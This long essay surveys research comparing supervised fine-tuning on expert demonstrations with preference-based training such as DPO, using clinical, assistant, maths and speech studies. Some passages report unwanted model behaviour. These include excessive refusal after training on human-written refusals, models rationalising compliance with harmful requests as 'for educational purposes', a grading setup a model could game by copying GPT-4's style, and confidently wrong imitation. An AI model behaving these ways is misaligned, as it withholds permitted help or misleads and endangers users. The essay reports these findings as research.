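Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT with DPO on four kinds of clinical task. They used SFT to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on preferred answers. They then trained the best SFT model further with DPO, pairing the same answers with wrong or worse ones.

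Most of the scores below are $F_1$ scores, which combine the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama: untrained, SFT, then DPO | Mistral: untrained, SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary infections ($F_1$) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
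| Summarising notes (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who should reply to a patient ($F_1$) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.58, 0.66 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent ($F_1$) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.52, not 0.58, for Mistral after SFT on choosing who should reply.)

SFT was enough to teach the models to spot infections, which required only the simple rule that a patient must have both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. DPO helped both models with exam questions, summaries and choosing who should reply, but only Llama got better at judging urgency. The study's preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), includes a fifth task, diagnosing the cause of low blood sodium from laboratory values, which neither method clearly improved.

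The triage data suggest that comparisons did better on the tasks that need more judgment because of the training method rather than any extra information. A message goes either to a physician or to a medical assistant, so a demonstration that answers "physician" already implies that "medical assistant" is wrong. Adding the wrong answer to make a pair gives the learner no new information about the norm. Yet DPO raised Llama's score from 0.58 to 0.74, so the demonstrations must already have contained the norm, and SFT had failed to extract it.

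Savage and colleagues propose that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while the contrast between good and bad answers in DPO lets a model recognise more complex patterns. They didn't test this explanation against others, such as the benefit of a second round of training on the same answers. But they trained each model until its error levelled off, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have produced the same gain. DPO needed roughly two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

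The other tasks reveal less about clinical judgment. In the exam questions, each rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random from the original multiple-choice test, so no physician had compared two attempts. For the summaries, a weaker model (Llama 2 7B) wrote the rejected versions, and GPT-4 both wrote the preferred ones and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning to write more like GPT-4.

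### What busy clinicians leave out

Hospitals already hold huge numbers of demonstrations, because clinicians answer patients' messages every day. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, trained three small models with SFT on 144,000 real replies from one American hospital system. They also worked with 13 physicians and nurses to name eight themes of good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and plans in case things get worse. For a second version, AI agents built around these themes created preference pairs for DPO. A third version had no extra training and received the themes in its prompt.

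| Share of replies with | Clinicians | Untrained | List of themes | SFT on real replies | DPO on theme pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| A contingency plan | 22% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 25% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 23% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% | 26% | 31% |

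The models' poor results in the first three rows may reflect the replies they were trained on rather than a limit of demonstrations. After 144,000 examples, the models still almost never asked the patient anything. But the clinicians' column averages three sets of test replies, and for two of those sets the researchers had paid clinicians to write ideal replies with the themes in front of them. The training replies came from clinicians working through a full inbox, who may rarely have asked questions. If so, SFT taught the models what clinicians do under pressure rather than what they think a good reply contains. The accountancy partner's routine letters might omit the phone call for the same reason.

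The pairs did better on questions, but this doesn't show that comparisons convey tacit judgment, because the physicians and nurses had helped put the themes into words before anyone made a pair. Just adding the list of themes to the prompt raised the share of replies with questions about symptoms from 2% to 26%.

The last two rows are better evidence for demonstrations. Untrained models offered an assessment or a treatment plan in more than four replies out of five, while clinicians usually held back. Giving the models the list of themes didn't correct this, probably because the list covered what a reply might include but not when to leave it out. SFT on real replies brought both shares close to the clinicians', so the examples evidently contained a norm of restraint that the list lacked. DPO on the theme pairs also made replies much more restrained, so demonstrations aren't the only way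 to teach this norm. An instruction not to diagnose by message might have worked too.

Some of these norms are less settled than the themes suggest. Seegmiller and colleagues scored each draft from 0 to 1 by how much of it a clinician could keep and how much the clinician would have to add. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another's, it scored 0.24. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the list of themes, scored 0.26. Clinicians' agreement on whether to include a contingency plan scored only 0.06, and some said such plans weren't worth the burden on patients.

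### When the model writes the better answer

Demonstrations are useful as long as the expert can write a better answer than the model. In medicine, this condition began to fail in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to build HealthBench, a test with 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but physicians who wrote without a model's answer scored lowest of all. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians' answers.

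OpenAI pointed out that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies, so the test may suit models better than it suits physicians. A physician who would ask the right questions in a consulting room might not think to type them all into one message. That matters for care, but less for training a chatbot, which needs examples of such messages.

The next version of the test, HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, gave physicians more help. They answered tasks in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports. Their answers scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The models' lead is more impressive because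 about a third of the examples came from physicians looking for weaknesses in the models, and the test over-represented the hardest conversations.

Direct judgments by physicians gave the same result. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians compared models' answers with those other physicians had written with unlimited time and web access. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy, communication and completeness. The model was also less likely to miss a warning sign, fail to refer someone for care or fail to ask for needed context.

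Physicians therefore noticed omissions in answers that other physicians had written with no time limit. This is the opposite of the best case for the strong claim, which was a norm that experts follow when they write but overlook when they judge. If physicians apply a norm about referral more reliably when they read an answer than when they write one, their written answers will teach it less reliably than their verdicts will. The same gap between judging and producing appeared among students and essay markers, but here it appears among experts.

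The physicians' lower average, 43.7 against the model's 59.0, isn't enough reason for them to stop writing answers, because they could still write the better answer in many cases. For illustration, if individual scores varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the physician's score were independent of the model's, the physician would do better on about 29% of questions. Training on all the physicians' answers would pull the model towards the lower average, but keeping the better answer to each question would give an average of about 64.

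Under the same assumptions, a physician who could always pick the better of two independent drafts by the model would reach about 70 without writing anything. The gain would be smaller in practice because drafts by one model tend to miss the same things. If neither draft asks about a drug that could be causing the symptoms, a physician who notices can add the question in one sentence. At this stage, an expert's writing is most valuable when it corrects something the model consistently leaves out, since a long answer written from scratch mostly repeats what the model can already do.

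Physicians now help OpenAI in large part by reviewing example answers. They had reviewed more than 700,000 by June 2026, and OpenAI says it turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria for measuring the models. Turning judgments into written criteria can leave out preferences that a model could learn by training directly on the verdicts, as Spangher and colleagues found with stories and citations.

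### Norms that were already on paper

For both professions, much of what changed in the models' answers had been put into words before training began. The scholars' framework explicitly covered framing and disagreement, and the judges' instructions repeated the main points. Med-PaLM's raters relied partly on accepted clinical guidelines to decide whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus. The clinicians' themes included asking questions and planning for complications. These cases are therefore weak evidence that demonstrations transmit something nobody could state, though they don't show that the models could have learned the norms from the words alone.

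Sencar and colleagues did not test the baseline with the framework in its prompt, so their results can't show how much the scholars' answers added to the written principles. They also didn't count how often each norm was followed before and after training. They report that some answers still sounded certain about questions on which scholars differ, while others discussed the disagreement without answering the question. Some accepted a question's assumptions without examining them, and others gave an explicitly Islamic frame to a question that didn't call for one.

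A rule to acknowledge legitimate disagreement doesn't specify when doing so becomes an excuse for not answering. The experts' examples may help by showing many applications of the rule, but comparisons between an answer that acknowledges a dispute and one that uses it to avoid the question could help too.

Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench gives some idea of how much written medical criteria leave to judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed more than 60,000 marks by physicians, each recording whether an answer met one criterion. Physicians marking the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The figure was 19.2% for criteria about hedging, 25.8% for emergency referral and 30.0% for asking for more context.

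Differences in how strictly physicians marked accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria for another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed about as often when the medicine was uncertain (13.4% of cases) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). The rate roughly doubled, to 28.0%, when the question was ambiguous or left out information that someone could have asked for. So physicians seem to share a sense of how to handle known medical uncertainty, but not of how a reply should deal with what the patient hasn't said.

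Some of that disagreement may reflect tacit judgment about the particular case, and some may be carelessness. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate the two because no physician marked the same answer twice. The difference matters because more examples could help a learner pick up a consistent but unstated judgment, but would only help it average out random variation.

The training data often leave out the cases that could settle this question. Sencar and colleagues dropped a small number of questions when reviewers couldn't agree on the preferred answer, often because the question had several plausible readings. Savage and colleagues left out ambiguous patient messages. Both decisions make the data cleaner, but they remove cases that written rules are least able to decide, where a learner would gain the most from an expert's judgment.

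## General-purpose assistants: controlled tests of the two kinds of data

Nobody trained a model on the religious scholars' choices without their answers, and the medical studies had similar gaps. Developers of general-purpose assistants have run more of the missing experiments, because they can collect answers cheaply or have another model write them. But their tasks involve few professional norms.

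### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers first used comparisons with large neural networks to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which a person could hardly control. Their system showed someone two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and the person picked the better one. A program learned a reward function from these choices while the robot practised to earn that reward, and new clips came from the robot's latest attempts. After 900 choices, made in less than an hour, a one-legged robot could do one backflip after another.

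The first clips came from an untrained robot, which presumably did nothing like a backflip. People's choices between poor attempts therefore taught the robot something its early attempts lacked, whereas 500 choices between a polite assistant's emails had not produced the jokes. One difference is that the robot kept producing new attempts to compare. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the choices at the start of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going endlessly. Another difference is that a letter either offers a phone call or doesn't, while a robot's movements vary by small degrees, so there is usually a slightly better tumble to choose.

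Whether someone can demonstrate a behaviour also depends on the equipment. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes using one video and human ratings to teach a simulated robot to backflip. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues trained a program on human demonstrations in 2018, then counted the same demonstrations as automatic winners in comparisons. DITTO, the method for imitating someone's emails, later also assumed that demonstrations were better than the model's own output.

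OpenAI used both demonstrations and comparisons to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. The contractors then ranked models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, and trained the language model to score well on it. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on the demonstrations 73% of the time. That is a large gain, but the second stage used more than twice as many prompts and started from a model that had already learned from the demonstrations. The result therefore shows that comparisons add something to demonstrations, but it doesn't show that they can replace them.

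Meta's Llama 2 team relied much more heavily on comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team got better results from a few thousand carefully written answers than from millions of examples in other datasets, and stopped after collecting 27,540. It checked 180 examples by hand and was surprised to find that the model's answers could often compete with the annotators'. The team then had annotators spend more of their time comparing answers and collected over 1.4 million comparisons, about 51 for every written answer.

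This is a good reason to stop paying those annotators to write, but it doesn't apply to every expert. One of their tasks was to write a poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements. A tax accountant in 2023 could probably write a much better letter to a client than the model could, although by 2025 physicians were losing that advantage in health chats. The annotators also followed written criteria when choosing, so their choices only partly reflected unstated judgment.

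Meta's safety data show a limit of comparisons. In 35% of the pairs, both answers were unsafe, so the winner was only the less bad of the two. The annotators labelled safety separately.

### Splitting a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested how results change when the same number of examples is divided differently between demonstrations and preference pairs, which the histories of InstructGPT and Llama 2 don't show. It used more than 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each run had between 100 and 20,000 examples, of which all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none were demonstrations and the rest were preference pairs. The models were trained first on the demonstrations with SFT, then on the pairs, usually with DPO.

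With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew, so did the best proportion of comparison pairs. For summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples that were one quarter demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 that were three quarters demonstrations.

Training without demonstrations usually gave worse results, especially in maths. Using a tenth of the budget or less for SFT before DPO improved scores on school maths problems by 15–20%. In one problem, a pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The untrained model answered $200. After 1,000 demonstrations, it worked in clear steps but subtracted the five dollars and got $94. After 10,000 preference pairs and no demonstrations, it wrote numbered steps that repeated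 the same meaningless sum. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs, it got $104.

Raghavendra and colleagues explain that the untrained model often answers without any steps, and DPO penalises straying far from what the model already does. The way they made the pairs suggests another reason. Both solutions in each pair came from a model that had already learned the step-by-step format from 1,000 demonstrations. If both solutions used the format, choosing between them could teach the learner little about it, because DPO learns from what distinguishes the winner from the loser. The format was in the pairs, but mostly on both sides. (Those 1,000 demonstrations don't count towards the budget either, so the pairs were not as independent of demonstrations as they look.)

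None of this required tacit judgment, since the instructions already described the format. The four tasks vary in how much they depend on unwritten standards:

| Task | Demonstrations | Pairs | How the study scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | GPT-4o's correct solutions | A small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Correct final answers |
| Following instructions | Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | Explicit checks, such as length |
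| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries by Reddit users | People's choices between summaries | GPT-4o's preference |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated answer to each prompt | The highest-rated answer over the lowest-rated | GPT-4o's preference |

Answers in maths and instruction following can be judged almost entirely by explicit standards. Summarising takes more tacit judgment, because someone has to decide which parts of a stranger's story matter, but GPT-4o judged the summaries by written criteria, including a preference for two or three sentences. Helpfulness also involves judgment, but the highest-rated answers served as the demonstrations, so both kinds of data came from the same ratings. None of the tasks compares demonstrations written by a professional with the same person's choices between answers.

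The study is more useful as evidence about cost. Its main results count a demonstration and a pair as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write an example and $0.67 for a preference judgment, and their GPT-4o demonstrations cost about twice as much as their pairs. Professional writing would cost far more. In the accountancy example, writing a letter takes ten times as long as making a choice. The study simulated that ratio for maths and instruction following, along with lower ratios, down to demonstrations that cost a fifth as much as pairs. Extra demonstrations were worthwhile only when the budget was small or writing was much cheaper than choosing. This suggests having an expensive expert write a modest set of answers and then make many choices between the learner's drafts, provided that some of those drafts are worth choosing.

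### What DPO learns from the winner

That proviso matters because, under the coverage theorem, a DPO step does nothing for a letter that appears in no pair. Pan and colleagues show that if a letter does appear, the step raises its probability when it wins more often than the model currently predicts and lowers it when it wins less often. For example, if the model's probabilities imply that a letter should win half its comparisons but it wins 80%, training makes that letter more likely.

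The theorem does not account for generalisation from one response to another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem and then train a real language model for one step on a single pair. As the theorem predicts, the winner became more likely, the loser less likely, and the probability of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response outside the pair that resembled the winner also became noticeably more likely. If letters offering a phone call win, a model may therefore also become more likely to offer a video call.

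This spillover can also do harm. When Kim and colleagues trained on a whole dataset at once, many of the preferred responses became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. They attribute it partly to similar responses shifting one another's probabilities in unwanted directions.

Pan and colleagues also work out where DPO would end up if training continued until the loss could fall no further:

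$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the shares of each response among the winners and the losers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's share. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to one. The formula assumes that the winner and loser in each pair are drawn independently. This fits good letters paired at random with the model's drafts, but not someone choosing between two drafts, because whether a draft wins then depends on the other draft.

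Suppose several partners at the accountancy firm answer the same client. Of their letters, 30% give only the amount due, 50% add an explanation and 20% also offer a phone call. The model writes these three kinds of letter 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. The partners' letters serve as the winners and the model's drafts as the losers.

| Letter | Model before training | Partners' letters | After DPO, $\beta = 1$ | After DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ |
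|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Amount and explanation | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Amount, explanation and phone call | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

At $\beta = 1$, dividing by the losers' shares cancels the reference model's shares, so the trained model reproduces the partners' mix exactly. That mix is also the target of SFT on the partners' letters. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula squares the ratio of winners to losers. That ratio is 20 for the letter that offers a phone call, and $20^2 \times 0.01 = 4$. The other two letters come to 0.15 and 0.64, so the phone call's share is $4/4.79$, or about 0.83. The model therefore offers a call about four times as often as the partners do.

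This is an improvement if clients are always better off with the offer. If the three letters score one, two and three points for quality, the partners' letters average 1.9 and the trained model's average 2.8. But if only one client in five wants a call, the model now routinely makes an offer that should be occasional. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At those values, the formula would put the offer of a call in nearly every letter, but developers usually stop training long before that point.

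In this example, the partners write the phone call into a fifth of the winning letters. If they only chose between two of the model's drafts, the phone call could appear in at most about 2% of the winners, so the model would need about ten times as many pairs to get the same number of winning letters with the call.

### Better winners or worse losers

Pan and colleagues tested whether the preferred or the rejected response in a pair matters more. They had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings of these responses from two datasets. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the answers with another model's and the scores are corrected for length. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

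| Winner and loser | Open Assistant | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best over high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best over medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best over low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best over worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| High over worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium over worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low over worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Improving the winner made a much larger difference than changing the loser. But improving the winner while keeping the same loser also widens the gap between them, so the table alone can't show whether the better winner or the wider gap helped. In another experiment on UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues improved both responses while keeping the gap about the same, which raised the score by 7 to 9 points. Keeping the same winners and widening the gap raised it by about one point.

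They also compared SFT on the best responses with a form of DPO that paired each of those responses with a new one from the model, using the new one as the rejected response. The scores were close, at 18.7 for SFT and 19.0 for DPO on Open Assistant, and 35.8 and 37.6 on UltraFeedback. They prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent when $\beta$ is small. The rejected responses are a random sample of the model's own outputs, so lowering their probabilities doesn't push the model in any particular direction on average. What remains is mostly SFT on the best responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

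This seems to conflict with the email study, in which DITTO also paired a person's writing with fresh drafts but clearly beat SFT. The penalty probably matters more with a few samples, which a model can easily memorise, than with the roughly 40,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Either way, when an expert writes every preferred response, DPO may learn mostly from the demonstrations.

But even training on pairs of a low-quality preferred answer and the worst rejected one doubled the score on UltraFeedback, from 12.7 to 25.8. This is hard to explain if the model only imitates good answers.

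### Two weak answers can improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, directly tested learning from weak answers. They removed answers from UltraFeedback that came from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. SFT on the winning answers lowered the larger model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from imitating worse answers. DPO on the full pairs raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5. For the smaller model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0.

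A simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues shows what the pairs add. They counted the bold headings in a model's answers and treated more headings as better. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. They then trained copies of it on answers with fewer than 5.9 headings and, as a check, on answers with nine.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
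| SFT on answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to three | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model made nearly every word a heading. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the count almost unchanged, so the difference within each pair caused the increase. No training answer had close to 81 headings. The coverage theorem, taken literally, implies that training would leave the probability of such an answer unchanged, but the network evidently learned to add more headings and did so far beyond the range of the examples.

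The effect also holds for useful skills. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 with DPO on answers that came largely from much bigger models. GPT-4o ranked those answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the version of Tülu 3 before DPO, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They replaced the original pairs with answers from two small models, always treating the larger model's answer as the winner. The larger model averaged 57.5, about the same as the starting model, and the smaller averaged 45.8. Training on these pairs raised Tülu 3's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data.

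They prove that this can work in a much simpler setting, where a program sorts points into two groups. Each program is represented by an arrow, and the further its arrow points from the ideal direction, the more mistakes it makes. Suppose the learner's arrow is 53 degrees off, so it gets about 30% of the points wrong. Two worse teachers are 73 and 84 degrees off and get 40% and 47% wrong. Copying either teacher could make the learner worse, but subtracting the worse teacher's arrow from the better one's gives an arrow that points at least partly in the ideal direction. When there are many dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the learner's own, so a limited amount of training in that direction helps. With too much training, the learner also picks up the teachers' errors.

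In a comparison of 21 datasets, results improved as the average gap in quality between winners and losers grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, and changed little beyond that. But pairs in which both answers were far better than the learner's own could do harm. Tülu 3 got worse when it was trained to prefer the answers of a 72-billion-parameter model to those of its 14- or 32-billion-parameter relatives. During training, it became less likely to produce either the winners or the losers. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. If so, asking the accountancy partner to choose between two excellent letters by colleagues might not help a weak learner, even if the choice reflects fine professional judgment.

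### A place to go and a direction to move

SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, so it helps only if they are better than what the model already writes. DPO trains it on the difference between two answers, so it can move a strong model in the direction from a bad answer to a mediocre one, and the model may go past both. SFT can also overshoot its examples, since training on answers with nine headings produced answers with nearly 25.

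This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of experiments. Pan and colleagues found that the winner's quality mattered most, but their weaker winners may have been worse than the model's own answers. Geng and colleagues also found that the winner's quality mattered in that range, but once the winners were about as good as the model's own answers, improving them further added little. Both teams started from the same version of Tülu 3, and their best scores on AlpacaEval 2 were almost the same, 36.5 and 36.1. But Geng and colleagues used far more prompts, which may have compensated for weaker winners.

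A learner can go beyond the answers it compares, so the strong claim for demonstrations can't depend on its being unable to. The claim is better supported by norms that involve a feature missing from all of those answers. If feedback favours an answer with three headings over one with two, the learner may infer that four would be better still. If feedback favours a letter with a longer explanation over one with a short explanation, the learner may infer that an even longer one would be better, but not obviously that it should suggest a phone call.

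Comparisons also have trouble teaching norms about the right amount, which include many professional standards, such as how much to warn a client or how often to ask a pupil another question. If every pair favours the letter with more warnings, the data don't show the learner when to stop. The partner can correct this by preferring three warnings to two and also three to four. The heading experiment had no pairs that favoured the smaller amount, because it defined more as better.

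Demonstrations show the right amount directly for the cases they cover, though a model trained on them with SFT may not apply it in new situations. Comparisons can also reveal overshooting if people judge new drafts as the model changes. For example, people shown an answer in which nearly every word is a heading would prefer a plainer one. *Llama 2* describes collecting comparisons in weekly batches for a related reason. The reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the assistant's answers change, so the team collected choices between the latest versions' answers before each new round of training. The endless volleys in Pong in 2017 had also pointed to the need to collect new comparisons during training.

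### When a person writes the winning answer

Using an expert's answer as the winner in every DPO pair has had mixed results, though it might be expected to combine the norm in demonstrations with the direction DPO adds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Index SLM Technical Report* when training a small chat model for Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, to refuse unsafe requests. In one version, the winner was a refusal written by a person and the loser was the model's own unsafe answer. In the other, the model wrote the refusal itself after being instructed to refuse.

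Training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other skills, while training on its own refusals avoided both problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the model gave to the human wording. DPO had to change the model a lot to favour that wording, and much of the change had nothing to do with when to refuse. This is evidence against using human wording unnecessarily, but it doesn't show that a model can do without human judgment, because people had already decided which requests to refuse and the instruction described the desired behaviour.

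Speech synthesis allows a more detailed test because researchers can measure whether listeners would understand the result. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) paired human recordings with a speech model's own attempts and always marked the recording as preferred. A speech recogniser got 3.9% of the model's words wrong before DPO, 4.6% after DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, and about 30% with $\beta$ at 0.01.

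Vu and colleagues found that every human recording they tested became less likely under DPO, although the recordings were always the winners. DPO raises the winner's likelihood only relative to the loser's, so both can fall as long as the loser's falls further. Two related methods that score winners and losers separately made nearly all the recordings more likely and lowered the error rate to about 3.7%. The demonstrations were the same, so whether they helped depended on the training method. But the improvement is small, and Vu and colleagues don't claim that it is statistically significant.

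The human recordings also lost most of their advantage in clarity before training began, when they were converted into the code the speech model uses to represent sound. Speech from another synthesiser kept its advantage. A written letter goes through no such conversion, but quality can also be lost when the learner sees only part of an expert's performance, as happened with surgical trainees who saw the robot's arms but not the surgeon's hands.

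Vu and colleagues also tried starting with winners that combined the opening of an expert's recording with the model's own continuation. This often repaired damage from training directly on the experts' speech, but didn't consistently improve on the original model.

A model's own answers can serve as the preferred answers in comparison data if they are selected reliably. Kim and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt, then replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the ones a reward model scored highest. A model trained on the new pairs beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. After a second round with answers from the improved model, the win rate rose to 58.6%. These gains are modest, and the reward model was itself trained on earlier judgments, but nobody in these experiments had to write a better answer than the model could.

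In the Bilibili experiments, DPO helped most with writing and open questions, while factual knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. Li and colleagues conclude that comparisons are most useful for tasks where people can tell better from worse but can't list everything that makes an answer good. That fits the idea that comparisons can carry tacit judgment, although the writing samples were ranked by a reward model rather than a person.

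Light editing could avoid the trouble with human wording. If the accountancy partner changes the model's draft only by adding an offer to phone, most of the edited letter is already probable for the model, and the offer is almost the only difference between the two versions. Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits of weak models' answers as a future source of pairs, but have not tested them.

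## When imitation copies the manner but not the judgment

The main objection to demonstrations is that learners can copy what experts write without having the knowledge and judgment behind it. A junior who has studied enough of the partner's letters can learn to open with the amount due and offer a phone call, but still get the amount wrong.

### The ChatGPT imitators

In early 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training models of up to 13 billion parameters, mostly on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

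The imitators did much worse on a test of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Size of model | Before training | After training on conversations | After training on short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Training on conversations made both models worse at facts but better at imitating ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a model without this training also used one 13% of the time, and a fully trained model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One model explained the difference between two algorithms in a tidy list that was completely wrong.

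Training on 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT did raise the scores, so imitation could improve accuracy on a narrow kind of question. Format may explain part of both changes, because the test counts only exact matches, which favours a model that has learned to answer in a few words.

The study is weaker evidence about norms. ChatGPT's confident tone suited its knowledge, and the imitators mainly lacked that knowledge. At least one norm did transfer. The imitators' output became less toxic as they learned to refuse requests the way ChatGPT does.

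Later studies got better results by having models imitate the working as well as the answer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model. The first learned from about 20,000 maths solutions by a larger model, with their long reasoning included. The second learned from the same solutions cut down to a short summary of the steps and the answer. The third learned from reasoning about a simple number game.

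| Training data | Contest maths | Coding | Science | Reward model's score for chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 0.53 |
| Solutions with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 1.42 |
| The same solutions, summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 2.11 |
| Number game with full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 1.36 |

The model trained on full reasoning improved at coding and science, although every example was a maths problem. Even the number game helped. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Training on full reasoning is like giving the junior accountant the partner's working papers as well as the letter.

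Imitating reasoning steps also has limits. Weaker models trained on the same data improved little or got worse, and they tended to write more without reasoning better. The stronger models needed repeated passes through the data, and after a single pass some of their other skills had declined. They also became less safe, because they learned to justify complying with harmful requests with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

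So imitation can transfer more than style if the demonstration shows the intermediate steps and the learner is capable enough to follow them. The tests in the table depend heavily on reasoning, though, so the gains don't show that imitation can teach the learner facts it lacks.

### What the expert saw

Experts often act on something the learner never sees. Suppose a physician sees a hundred patients with the same complaint, notices that thirty of them look grey and sweaty, and sends those thirty to hospital. A model trained on transcripts of these visits can't find any pattern in who goes to hospital, because the transcripts contain only the words spoken.

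In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao describes what such a model learns. The probability of a reply $x$ is an average over everything the physician might have seen, $h$:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing a reply from this average is the same as guessing what the physician saw and treating the guess as an observation. The model sends about thirty patients in a hundred to hospital, but only about nine of them are among the thirty who need to go. More transcripts wouldn't help, and every reply would look like one the physician might have given.

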